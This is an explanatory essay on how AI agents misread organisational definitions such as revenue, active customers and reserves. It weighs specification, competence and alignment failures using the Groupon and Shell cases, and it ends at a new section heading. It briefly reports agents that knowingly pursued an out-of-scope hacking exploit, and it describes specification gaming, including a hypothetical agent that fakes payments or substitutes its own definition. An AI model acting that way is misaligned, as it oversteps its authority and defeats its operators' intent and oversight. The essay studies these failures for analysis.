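# When AI agents misread an organisation's definitions: misinterpretation as a specification failure

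## What are institutional definitions, and what goes wrong when an AI agent misreads one?

An institutional definition is the meaning that an organisation or rule-maker with authority has given a term. "Revenue", "active customer" and "reserves" are ordinary English, but inside a company an accounting standard, a contract, a law or a decision by the finance department determines what they cover. Their meanings can differ between companies, and between departments of the same company.

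New employees learn these meanings from colleagues and manuals. Organisations now also give the work to AI agents, which may have little more than a database and a one-line instruction. An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that works through a task in several steps by querying data, calling tools and taking actions, such as changing a price or sending an email.

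An AI agent finds data by using a schema, which is the structure of a database, including its tables, their columns and the links between them. The schema shows that the accounts table has a column called "status", but not what "active" means in that column. An ontology can fill some of that gap. It is an explicit, usually formal, description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, and it might include the rule that a free trial is not a subscription. The specification is broader. It includes everything an AI agent can use to learn what its users want: instructions, definitions, descriptions of the data, worked examples and tests.

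According to a briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, summarised in MIT Sloan's *Why a semantic layer is pivotal to your AI strategy* (August 2026), when companies pull data out of the applications where it originated, they often strip away the business context that gave it meaning. Different systems may also label the same customers differently and apply different rules to them. An AI system that works across them can then produce an answer that is technically plausible but wrong.

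An AI agent misreads a term when it acts on a meaning other than the authorised definition, without intending to depart from that definition. The authorised definition is the one the responsible owner has approved for a given purpose and date.

### The "counts as" form

In *What Is an Institution?*, the philosopher John Searle (2007) defined an institution as a collectively accepted system of rules that lets people create institutional facts. The rules typically take the form "X counts as Y in C", which expresses meanings that rest on a decision. Smit and Buekens (2023) explain that X is the natural object, Y is its institutional description and C is the context. Their example is a president, who holds the position because the country's governing institution recognises it, not because of any physical property.

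Business terms fit the form well. For example, a customer's account (X) counts as active (Y) in the monthly finance report (C). The same account may not count as active in the product team's dashboard, a different C, although the account itself is unchanged.

Temperature, unlike revenue, does not depend on an organisation's rules. People chose where to put zero on the Celsius scale, and a thermometer can be faulty, but no committee's decision changes how hot the water in a pan is, and anyone who doubts a reading can take another. More measurement would not settle a company's revenue. Someone who knew every payment, delivery and signature in its history would still need to know which rule applied. In the first printing of *What is an institution?*, Searle (2005) recalled that his teachers at Oxford presented "savings equals investment" in the same tone as force equals mass times acceleration.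 Databases can also make institutional facts look like physical ones, because they store revenue and temperature in the same kind of numeric column.

Searle had treated a blip on a computer disk as something that can count as money. In an exchange with Searle, the philosopher Barry Smith objected that the blip merely represents money, and that Searle had confused the record of a thing with the thing itself. Smith's distinction is useful for business data because it helps separate data errors from misreadings. A row marked "active" is a record about a customer, and if it is out of date, that is a data error. An agent can misread what "active" means even when every record in the database is correct.

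### Revenue

On 1 November, a hypothetical software firm signs a 12-month, $120,000 contract to provide hosted software evenly over the term. In the same quarter, October to December, it sells $50,000 of a partner's products and earns a 10% commission on them. Its revenue for the quarter could be any of three figures.

| Meaning of "revenue" | New contract | Partner's products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
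| Value signed | $120,000 | $50,000 | $170,000 |
| Earned, partner sales counted gross | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Earned, partner sales counted net | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |

The $20,000 is two months of the contract at $10,000 a month. A sales director has good reason to watch the $170,000, which reflects how well the team sold. For the published accounts, though, the firm must report $25,000 if it acts as the partner's agent. ("Agent" here has its older accounting sense, a party that arranges for somebody else to supply the customer, and has nothing to do with AI.)

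ASC 606 governs revenue recognition in the United States, and IFRS 15 governs it in the many countries that use international standards. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) issued the two as a converged standard in May 2014. Under its main provision, which Treasury News Network quotes, a company recognises revenue to depict the transfer of promised goods or services to customers. Signing a contract doesn't transfer any goods or services. By 31 December the firm has provided two of the twelve months of service, so it has earned $20,000 of the $120,000.

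How the firm reports sales of the partner's products depends on whether it controls them. Under the amended US text that FASB (2016) published, a company that controls a product before the customer receives it is a principal and reports the full price as revenue, while a company that never controls the product is an agent and reports only its fee or commission. In one FASB example that resembles the invented firm, a website sells goods that suppliers price and ship, and the operator keeps 10%. The operator is an agent, so it reports only that commission as revenue.

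An AI agent could reach $25,000 for a bad reason, by booking the sale net because it found the words "10% commission" in the contract. Payment by commission used to be on the list of signs that a company is an agent, but FASB removed it. The remaining indicators concern who is primarily responsible for fulfilling the promise to the customer, who bears the risk of unsold or returned stock, and who sets the price. Relying on the commission would give the right treatment for this partner but might give the wrong one for another.

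Even a correct reading of the rule does not always produce a number. The committee that interprets international standards considered a software reseller who negotiates the price with the customer and bears the cost if the customer rejects the licences. The manufacturer issues those licences in the customer's name and is responsible for the software's functionality. According to the IASB's *Principal versus Agent* (2022), the committee explained how to apply the test but left the conclusion to the reseller's judgement, although two of the 15 outside respondents had asked for a conclusion or more guidance. BDO's *Revenue recognition by software resellers*, a note from an accounting firm, describes an investigation by the Australian regulator and restatements that ran to millions without any effect on net profit. In such borderline cases, an AI agent would need the company's own ruling as well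 as the standard.

### Active customers

The invented firm has 1,000 paying accounts. In the last 30 days, people logged in to 640 of them and to 60 free-trial accounts. Finance treats an account as active if it pays, and counts 1,000. The product team treats an account as active if somebody has used it in the last 30 days, and counts 700.

The two departments' totals differ by 300, but they disagree about 420 accounts: 360 that pay without logging in, which only finance counts as active, and 60 trials, which only the product team counts as active. Each of these accounts is a distinguishing case, a record on which two candidate definitions give different answers.

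Suppose a marketing manager tells an AI agent to offer inactive customers 20% off. The manager wants to win back customers who have stopped paying, and finance's definition is the authorised one for anything that affects prices. The agent finds a last-login column in the schema, selects the paying accounts with no login in 30 days, and applies the discount to them. The customers who have stopped paying receive no offer. The discount takes $100 off the $500 that each of the 360 selected accounts pays, so the firm loses $36,000 if all of them would have paid full price. If some were about to cancel, the loss is smaller.

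No error message appears. The query is valid, the column exists, the account numbers are genuine and the discount is exactly 20%. If the AI agent reported that it had sent the offer to 360 inactive customers, the product team would consider the report accurate. A reviewer would notice the error only if they knew that "inactive" had another meaning and that the other meaning governed discounts.

Real companies' counts can diverge much further. Groupon, which sells discount vouchers for local businesses, had to define its terms for investors before its 2011 share offering. Groupon (2011) reported 50.6 million subscribers at the end of 2010 and 9.0 million customers. A subscriber was anyone with an account who had not unsubscribed, and someone who had registered twice might be counted twice. A customer was anyone who had bought a voucher since January 2009, so neither figure shows how many people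 were still buying.

Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews such offerings, questioned the company about these terms. They suggested that some website visitors had become subscribers without meaning to, because the opening page asked for an email address. Winston & Strawn (2011), Groupon's lawyers, replied that visitors could get past the page by clicking the logo and that the number of accidental subscribers was not significant.

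In the same filing, the row for "featured merchants" shows 66,289 for 2010 and 190,795 for the first nine months of 2011. A footnote explains that figures before the end of March 2011 count deals, while later ones count unique merchants. An AI agent that calculated merchant growth from the table without reading the footnote would get a meaningless percentage.

### Reserves

"Reserves" varies by industry, to the point where the things it covers have almost nothing in common.

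| Organisation | Usual meaning of "reserves" | What a rise tends to indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Foreign currency, gold and similar assets that it holds; also the deposits that commercial banks keep with it | More capacity to support the currency; or more central-bank money in the banking system |
| Insurer | A liability for claims it expects to pay | Larger expected claims |
| Lender | An allowance for loans that borrowers may not repay | Larger expected losses, or a larger loan book |
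| Oil company | Oil and gas in the ground that it expects to recover, measured in barrels | More to sell in future |

At a central bank, "reserves" can mean either an asset or a debt that the bank owes to commercial banks. At an oil company, the word means oil still in the ground. An AI agent that ranked a portfolio of companies by growth in reserves could place a lender whose reserves grew because its loans were deteriorating next to an oil company that had just made a discovery, and treat both as good news.

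### Groupon's revenue

Human finance departments also apply the wrong definition, sometimes in public. When they do, a misreading can be hard to separate from a choice.

Groupon collected the full price of each voucher, kept part of it and passed the rest to the restaurant or shop. Until 2011 it reported the full amount as revenue. Under the US rule of the time, a predecessor of ASC 606, whether it could do so depended largely on whether it was the "primary obligor", the party mainly responsible to the customer. In a letter of 10 August 2011, Winston & Strawn argued that Groupon was the primary obligor because it promised a refund if the merchant failed to deliver satisfactorily. SEC staff then pointed to the terms on Groupon's website, under which the merchant issued the voucher and was fully responsible for the goods and services.

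Winston & Strawn's letter of 29 August 2011 defended Groupon's gross figure, partly by arguing that it gave investors more detail about what merchants received, and suggested new wording for the website. Winston & Strawn's letter of 6 September 2011 offered to show net revenue with gross billings above it, acknowledged that this layout did not conform precisely to the standard, and asked the staff to allow for the novelty of the daily-deal industry. In Winston & Strawn's letter of 16 September 2011, Groupon gave way and acknowledged the staff's position that the change was a restatement. The change reduced reported revenue for the first half of 2011 from $1,522.7 million to $688.1 million. In its amended filing of 1 November, Groupon described the old presentation as an "error". Reported revenue for 2010 went from $713.4 million to $312.9 million, while the net loss stayed at $413.4 million.

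Groupon's original treatment of revenue was plausibly a misreading, since the refund promise was a real obligation and the company explained its reasoning to the regulator. Its arguments in late August and September look more like choice, because they concern which figure would serve investors best, and at one point the company openly asks for an exception. This is still some way short of concealment, since the 2010 accounts had already shown a gross profit of $280.0 million. Most of the correction consisted of moving that figure, with refunds and loyalty credits reclassified, into the row labelled "revenue". The letters don't establish what Groupon's managers believed when they first chose the gross figure.

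### Shell's proved reserves

Shell's case concerned the meaning of "proved". Under the rules in force at the time, oil companies listed in the United States could generally report only proved reserves to the SEC. These were quantities that a company could expect with "reasonable certainty", based on geological and engineering evidence, to extract from known reservoirs at the prices and costs of the day. Between January and May 2004, Shell announced that 4.47 billion barrels of oil equivalent, about 23% of the proved reserves it had reported for the end of 2002, did not meet the definition. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Royal Dutch Petroleum Company* (2004), an order that Shell settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's press release of the same day, *Royal Dutch Petroleum Company and the "Shell" Transport and Trading Company, P.L.C* (2004), reports a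 penalty of $120 million and a further £17 million for the British regulator.

Part of the overstatement fits the description of a misreading. Since at least the 1970s Shell had trained its staff on internal guidelines, and people in the local operating units made the first decision on how to classify each volume. The SEC's definition required an existing market for the oil or gas and a commitment by Shell to develop the field, but for undeveloped frontier fields the guidelines required neither. An engineer who followed the guidelines could therefore book barrels that were not "proved" and have no reason to suspect it. The internal auditor, a retired engineer working part-time without staff, observed in January 2003 that the operating units generally had a poor grasp of both the guidelines and the SEC's rules.

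Shell's guidelines were also partly a matter of choice. For several years the company had lagged its competitors on the reserves replacement ratio, which compares new proved reserves with the oil and gas a company has produced. In 1997 it commissioned a team to examine whether its reporting was too conservative. The team considered the estimation method that American competitors used, but Shell declined to adopt it for all fields, in part because it was unlikely to raise the ratio much. Shell instead revised its rules for mature fields in 1998, which produced nearly 40% of the proved reserves it added that year. Its only public disclosure was a sentence saying that it had refined its estimation methods.

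After early 2002, Shell's top managers could no longer credibly claim ignorance. On 11 February the managing directors received a note warning that the guidelines were "no longer fully aligned with the SEC rules". It listed as at risk roughly 1 billion barrels in doubtful projects and another 1.3 billion in fields whose licences might expire before the oil was produced. Shell removed none of these barrels from its reported reserves at that time. In October the head of exploration and production wrote to the group chairman that reading the disclosure requirements "literally" would leave the company with "a real problem". The SEC concluded that Shell knew its reported reserves fell short of the rule, or was reckless in not knowing.

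The Gorgon gas field off Australia went through both stages. In 1997, Shell booked more than 550 million barrels there under its guidelines at the time, without a sales contract, a firm development plan or a final decision to invest. When further work in 1999 pointed to more gas, Shell didn't book the new volumes because no market existed, but it kept the 1997 booking. By December 2002, its own staff recognised the booking as "dodgy" even by the company's lenient standards, but it stayed on the books until 2004. An AI agent that followed Shell's guidelines exactly in 1997 could have made the same booking.

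## Is a misread definition a failure of specification, competence or alignment?

When the marketing agent gives $36,000 of discounts to the wrong customers, the firm has to decide what to fix. If the specification is at fault, finance should put its definition of "inactive" where agents will see it. If the agent lacked competence, the firm needs a better model or better search tools. If the agent is misaligned, meaning roughly that it pursues something other than what people want from it, a better glossary may not help at all. The developer who trained the model is then responsible for fixing the problem.

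Researchers disagree about where to draw the lines between failures of specification, competence and alignment. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values. They found that definitions of alignment varied widely and were often shallow, and that some papers gave none.

### The argument for specification failure

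A specification failure occurs when a specification permits an interpretation that its authors would reject. The argument that misread definitions are specification failures has three premises.

1. The agent pursues something that the words permit.
2. The words permit more than the institution meant.
3. The institution would reject the result.

If all of them hold, the agent followed its instructions and the instructions were too loose. But any of them can fail.

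An agent may have the right definition and still get the query wrong, for instance by linking two tables on the wrong column, in which case rewording the definition would not help. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, uses the agent's written reasoning to classify such cases. It counts a case as a true unintended behaviour if the agent deliberately planned towards the harm, and as a general mistake, which reflects limited capability, if the agent slipped while pursuing a harmless goal. The discount agent fits neither category well, because it deliberately selected those 360 accounts but its goal was harmless.

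Repeated runs offer another kind of evidence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes between runs. It calls variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". Suppose the invented firm's correct revenue is $25,000 and an agent reports $70,000 every time. All of the error is bias, so incoherence is zero. If the agent instead reports $70,000 on half its runs and $25,000 on the other half, its average is $47,500. That average is $22,500 too high, and each run is also $22,500 away from it, so bias and variance contribute equally to the squared error and incoherence is 50%. A steady error suggests that the agent has settled on a wrong reading, while an intermittent one suggests that it is choosing between readings. Neither pattern shows the cause, since an agent that never opens the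 glossary will also be wrong very consistently.

Whether the wording permits too much depends on what counts as part of the specification. The manager's one-line instruction allows both meanings of "inactive". But the specification also includes definitions and data descriptions, and if finance's glossary is part of it, the whole may allow only one meaning. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, which is a property of language, from underspecification, which occurs when a request and its context together don't settle what the user wants. An ambiguous request can therefore be fully specified if its context settles what the user wants.

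Loose wording is also often harmless. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. If an agent emails the invented firm's "active customers" about a ten-minute outage, finance's definition leaves out 60 trial users and the product team's leaves out 360 payers who haven't logged in for a month. Neither omission does much harm, but the same loose wording became expensive when the agent could change prices.

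It is easy to claim afterwards that the institution would reject the result. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that people can describe almost any harmful outcome as "unintended" if nobody fixed the intention beforehand. He compares the problem to negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. The equivalent standard for a misread definition is the authorised definition in force on the day. By that standard, the agent would still have misread the definition even if the discount had persuaded many of the 360 customers to renew and the manager had been delighted. Where no definition existed, the claim that the institution would reject the result is a guess about what finance would have decided.

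Sometimes the people who wrote a definition are satisfied with it but someone else objects. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates specification, which defines the desired behaviour, from validation, which establishes whether the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. An agent that followed Shell's 1997 guidelines would have satisfied the company's specification but broken the SEC's rule. More precise wording would not have helped unless it also changed what the guidelines required.

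### An aligned agent can still be wrong

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) takes a broad view of alignment, in which an agent should behave as a human wants, and treats a designer's mistakes in the specification as one source of misaligned behaviour. By that standard, the discount is an alignment failure caused by a specification failure.

They also describe a narrower idea, intent alignment, which they credit to the researcher Paul Christiano. It requires only that the agent be trying to do what the human wants. An agent can meet that condition and still misunderstand an instruction. Learning more about the person it works for would make the agent a better assistant but not more aligned.

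This is the most serious objection to treating misread definitions as an alignment problem. It depends on two readings of the sentence "the agent is trying to do what the manager wants", which philosophers call *de dicto* (about the words) and *de re* (about the thing). On the de dicto reading, the sentence is true of the discount agent, which aims to do whatever the manager wants but is mistaken about what that is. On the de re reading, it is false, because the manager wants a particular thing, a discount for people who have stopped paying, and the agent is trying to do something else. Intent alignment uses the de dicto reading, so the agent counts as aligned.

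Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar distinction. It reserves "misalignment" for harm that an AI system causes knowingly, against its developer's intent. Harm that the system causes unknowingly is a mistake, as when an agent overloads a power line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. However, the plan uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include instinct-like biases that a model has learned and cases where training has led a model to honestly believe that a harmful action is good. If training had pushed an agent towards whichever definition gives the more impressive figure, its misreadings might count as misalignment even on this account.

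Other researchers use "misalignment" in nearly the opposite way. She and colleagues apply it specifically to agents that act without malice on a misunderstanding or an unjustified assumption. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, sorts more than 3,600 failures into problems of tool use, logic and alignment. It classes an agent that unknowingly redefines its goal at the outset as an alignment failure. Anthropic, quoted in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), lists "dangerous misunderstandings of user requests" as one origin of misaligned intentions. A statistic about "misaligned agents" may therefore include or exclude misread definitions, depending on who compiled it.

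Some alignment researchers objected to the narrow definition because it classes urgent problems as "competence", which implies they can wait. Their examples were helping people to understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. An agent with excellent motives could fail badly at either. Defenders of the narrow definition conceded that terminology should not settle priorities, and said they mainly wanted to discuss the problems separately.

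Critics also doubted that the line is clear. A system that learns what people want by watching them could start from such poor assumptions about human behaviour that it infers an entirely wrong goal. It would still be "trying" to do what they want, but it is hard to distinguish this from pursuing something unrelated. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to define an AI system's intent mathematically, and that asking the system is not enough because its answer may not be trustworthy.

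The objection seems to refute the claim that the discount agent's intentions were misaligned. It does not affect the argument for specification failure, which is about the instructions, not the agent's motives. An agent can be aligned in the narrow sense and still act on a bad specification, as a loyal employee can.

Under the narrow definition, trying to do what the manager wants also includes trying to find out what that is, with an effort that reflects the stakes and how disruptive it would be to interrupt. Suppose the agent noticed two columns that could each define "inactive", saw that the choice would affect $36,000, and picked one without opening the glossary. We would have some reason to doubt how hard it was trying. If the second meaning never occurred to it, we could infer little about its aims from the same choice.

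### From intention to behaviour

Kenton and colleagues use a scheme that Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, also at DeepMind, published in 2018. The ideal specification is what the designer intended, and the design specification is what the designer implemented. Ortega and Maini also define a revealed specification, the one that best describes what the system does. In the discount example, the ideal specification covers people who have stopped paying. The design specification consists of the phrase "inactive customers", the schema and whatever else the agent could consult. The revealed specification covers paying accounts with no login in 30 days.

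If the firm never gave the agent finance's definition, the gap lies between the ideal and the design. If the agent had the definition and ignored it, the design was sound and the gap lies between the design and the behaviour. Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) built a comparable test into a set of simulated environments, each with a reward that the agent can observe and a hidden measure of what the designers want. They classify the difficulty as a specification problem when the two differ and as a robustness problem when they match. A company could run a similar test by giving the agent the full authorised definition and repeating the task. If the error disappears, the agent could apply the definition but had lacked it, and the company would next need to find out why it was missing.

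### Contracts that nobody can finish

It may be unreasonable to expect a specification without gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI designer to someone drafting a contract. A complete contract would state what the other party receives for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers have long recognised that this is usually impossible, because drafters cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some conditions. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification in AI is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

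People can work under incomplete contracts because norms from outside the contract fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person whose contract mentions only boxes walks around the vase, because she expects a penalty from a court, an employer or her own conscience if she doesn't. A fixed list of such norms would not be enough for the robot, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, people may not care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out how a particular community would judge an action.

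This helps less with "inactive" than with the vase. Most adults know not to smash other people's property, but a newcomer couldn't work out from any general norm that finance's definition governs discounts at one software firm. A norm could still help indirectly, since a sensible newcomer would probably check with someone before changing the price that 360 customers pay.

Some gaps are deliberate. Parties to a contract may leave a term open because they plan to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a third party to decide. Similarly, the committee left the software reseller's accounting to the reseller's own judgement. An agent that finds such a gap needs to know who has the authority to fill it.

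*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws on the same argument and proposes a separate guardrail that would stop an agent's action if, under any plausible interpretation of the safety specification, the probability of a violation were too high. If the firm had a rule against unauthorised discounts, this guardrail would stop the campaign, because on one plausible reading of "inactive" all 360 discounts break the rule. It might also stop a lot of harmless work, because many business terms have more than one plausible reading.

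### Who knows what, and whose meaning counts

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also borrows from economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent, and this can go wrong because the agent has the wrong objective, one side lacks information, or several principals want different things. In the economic version, an agent that wants exactly what its principal wants can still act against the principal's wishes if it doesn't know enough, which describes the discount agent fairly well.

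LaCroix's discussion of AI, however, is mostly about people who cannot see or verify what a system is doing. A misread definition starts with an agent that lacks information the company has. Only later does the manager lack information too, because the agent's report gives no sign that anything is wrong.

LaCroix also holds that alignment is always relative to some principal. The product team's count of active customers is right for the product team and wrong for finance, so somebody has to decide whose count applies to the task.

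### Shared concepts

Even when a definition is clear and in the right place, the agent has to connect its words to the things its writers had in mind. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background. Its answers would have looked right as long as wolves appeared with snow. They also recall a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the speaker's behaviour fits both.

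Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) show in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* how an observer who doesn't share a person's concepts can misjudge that person's values. In their example, Alice likes a bakery inside a closed courtyard. She could reach it through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she buys her coffee at a fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

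The paper puts a ceiling on the cost of this kind of mistake. Let *T* be the true rules by which actions lead to outcomes, and *T̃* the simplified version in the person's head. *R*max is the largest reward available, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. The ceiling applies to the gap in performance between an observer who takes *T̃* into account and one who assumes *T*:

gap ≤ [*γ* × *R*max / (1 − *γ*)²] × (the largest difference between *T* and *T̃* for any situation and action)

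The multiplier *γ*/(1 − *γ*)² is 90 when *γ* is 0.9 and 9,900 when *γ* is 0.99. The formula therefore allows a small conceptual mismatch to produce a large error when an action has distant consequences, but it gives the worst case and doesn't predict the usual error.

In the team's simulations, an observer that considered only rewards confidently inferred the wrong preference for people in Alice's position. An observer that inferred concepts and rewards together inferred the right one. The researchers gave the same puzzles to 100 people, whose answers were closer to the second observer's. The mathematics does not transfer directly to a company's agent, which overlooks what a word covers rather than what a person knows. But in both cases, a mistake about concepts can look like a mistake about goals.

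Alignment theorists worry about a more basic version of this problem, sometimes called the pointing problem. Designers want an AI to care about something they have a concept for, but the AI may categorise the world differently. The designers' word might then pick out something that overlaps with what they meant but differs from it in unfamiliar situations. No authority can settle the boundary of a concept such as wellbeing.

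Many institutional definitions are easier in this respect. Finance can rule that an account is active if it has paid an invoice this month, and a program can check that against the records. The difficulty returns when a definition relies on judgement, as the accounting rule on "control" does. An agent's idea of control could match the accountants' for ordinary retail sales but differ for software licences.

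### Five cases

The word "misread" covers errors with quite different remedies. It helps to ask who was in the best position to prevent each one.

| What happened | Who could best have prevented it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the definition | The owner of the term | Specification |
| The owner wrote it ambiguously | The owner of the term | Specification |
| The definition was clear, but the agent did not find it | The agent's developer, or whoever set up its access | Mostly competence |
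| Several valid definitions conflicted | Someone with authority over all the owners | Specification |
| The agent understood the definition and disregarded it | The model's developer | Alignment |

Suppose the invented firm launches a plan that charges only for use, and a customer on it uses nothing for a month. Finance counts accounts that pay, but nobody has decided whether this account counts as paying, so no agent, however capable, can look up the answer. The agent can prevent the damage by noticing the gap and reporting it, but only the owner of the term can decide whether the account counts.

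Ambiguous wording leaves the owner with most of the responsibility too. If the glossary says that an active customer has "activity in the last 30 days", a payment and a login both seem to qualify. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in the written principles that developers use to train models. A model told to minimise harm might count only physical harm in one case and include reputational harm in the next. The researchers tested two remedies from law on 5,000 scenarios. One was to revise the ambiguous rules, and the other was to tell the models which method of interpretation to use. Both made a panel of AI interpreters more consistent. That supports blaming the wording, though a consistent panel can still agree on a meaning that the drafters did not want.

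When a clear definition exists and the agent misses it, the specification is not at fault. Groupon's footnote about counting deals and then merchants was in the same filing as the table, and an agent that computed growth without reading it would have been careless. Responsibility shifts to the firm if the definition was in a folder the agent had no permission to open. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), which approaches the subject from requirements engineering, treats specifying requirements and communicating them as separate problems, so a firm can specify a definition well and still fail to communicate it. A fair test is whether a competent agent with the same access would have found the definition.

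When valid definitions conflict, an organisation needs a rule for which one takes precedence. Legal systems have several such rules. He and colleagues mention the clause that puts US federal law above conflicting state law, and a canon under which two truly contradictory provisions, adopted together, both have no effect. They found few such rules in the training of AI models. In one public exercise to collect principles for a model, participants proposed both that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations and that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists specification for several stakeholders separately from specification for one. Neither finance nor the product team can resolve their disagreement alone, so the person who could have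 prevented the error is whoever both departments report to.

The discount example could belong to more than one row. Finance's definition governs anything that affects prices. If the firm had written that rule where the agent could read it, the agent missed a clear definition. If only the finance staff knew the rule, the agent had no written definition to follow. The agent's output would be the same in both cases, so the company has to check what the agent could see before assigning blame. For AI failures in general, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends tracing the error to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these before blaming the objective.

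An agent that understands a definition and disregards it has not misread anything. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents recognised that the attack was not what their operators intended, and carried on. One noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing it. That agent already knew what its operators wanted, so there was no misunderstanding for a glossary entry to correct. Shell's managers were in a similar position after the note of February 2002.

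Such behaviour can be specification gaming or plain disobedience. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, the designers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down instead. Suppose an agent must reduce the number of inactive customers and knows that the finance department defines them as people who have stopped paying. The agent games the specification if it books a one-cent payment to each of their accounts, and disobeys if it replaces finance's definition with one of its own that gives a lower number.

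The definition of gaming does not mention understanding, and the Lego robot presumably had no idea what its designers wanted. Read literally, the definition would also cover the discount agent, which gave 20% off to customers who were inactive in one sense of the word. The difference is that the robot's training rewarded it for finding any route to a high score, including a loophole, while nothing in the discount example rewards the agent for choosing the wrong accounts. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* makes the same distinction, with separate categories for an agent that unknowingly redefines its goal and one that deliberately cuts the scope of its task or games the evaluation.

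### Is this just data governance?

A sceptic could say that companies have dealt with inconsistent definitions for decades, and that the remedy is ordinary data governance, which means appointing owners, writing definitions down and keeping them current. This is largely correct for missing, ambiguous and conflicting definitions, because the specification needs repair whether a person or an AI agent reads it. Shah and colleagues take a similar view of AI mistakes in general. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and they recommend more capable models, staged deployment and automatic checks on actions.

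Their reassurance is too narrow for the sceptic, though. Shah and colleagues are concerned with harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, and they set mistakes aside because ordinary precautions already make human mistakes on that scale extremely unlikely. Losing $36,000 or misstating a firm's revenue is far less severe, and their argument gives no reason to think such errors will be rare. Data governance also developed for readers who could fill in what a glossary left out, so a glossary that worked for analysts for years may omit too much for an agent.

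The sceptic might add that a new human analyst would make the same mistake, which is quite possible. Common sense doesn't include finance's rule about discounts, and Shell's trained engineers applied the wrong test for years. The comparison weakens any claim that misread definitions reveal something peculiar to AI. It is a weaker defence of deploying the agent, because companies rarely let new analysts reprice 360 accounts on their first day without a colleague looking at the list.

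### What autonomy, speed and scale change

McKinlay and colleagues judged autonomy to be among the most prominent reasons researchers worry about value alignment. They quote an argument by Vamplew and colleagues that a wider range of actions makes good behaviour harder to ensure and bad behaviour more harmful. If an analyst misreads a definition and reports the wrong customer count, some readers may notice the error before anyone acts on it. They lose that chance when an agent goes straight from the count to the discount.

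An agent's speed gives people less time to object. It could finish the campaign before anyone had opened the first email, whereas an employee applying 20 discounts a day by hand would take 18 working days, and a puzzled customer or a colleague in finance could stop the campaign in the first week.

Running an AI agent at scale can make a misread definition harder to notice, because every copy may make the same mistake. If ten analysts each have an independent 10% chance of using the wrong definition of revenue, on average one of them is wrong, and there is about a 65% chance that their figures disagree, which alerts the firm. Ten copies of one AI agent that always make the same choice, with the same 10% chance of a wrong one, also produce one wrong figure on average. But there is a 90% chance that all the copies are right and a 10% chance that all of them are wrong, so their figures always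 agree and the firm never sees a discrepancy.

Greater capability doesn't clearly help. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a stronger system may find a solution that is far from the intended one and that a weaker system would have missed, so correct specification can become more important as systems improve. LaCroix proposes a "scaling hypothesis" under which alignment gets harder as AI systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people, though he presents it as a structural claim, not a theorem. A company that moves one agent from finance to every department would test this hypothesis on a small scale, because each department has its own meanings for terms.

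Copies of an agent may not err as uniformly as in the example. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Running a long task several times and comparing the answers would catch some of these incoherent errors, but not a wrong definition that every copy reads from the same file.

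## How often do agents misread definitions, and do stronger models do it less?

Most tests of AI agents record only whether an answer is right. An agent that miscounts active customers because of a faulty query gets the same zero as one that used the wrong team's definition. Estimates of how often agents misread definitions therefore depend on studies that also sort wrong answers by cause, and those studies use different categories.

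### Fewer failures and a different mix

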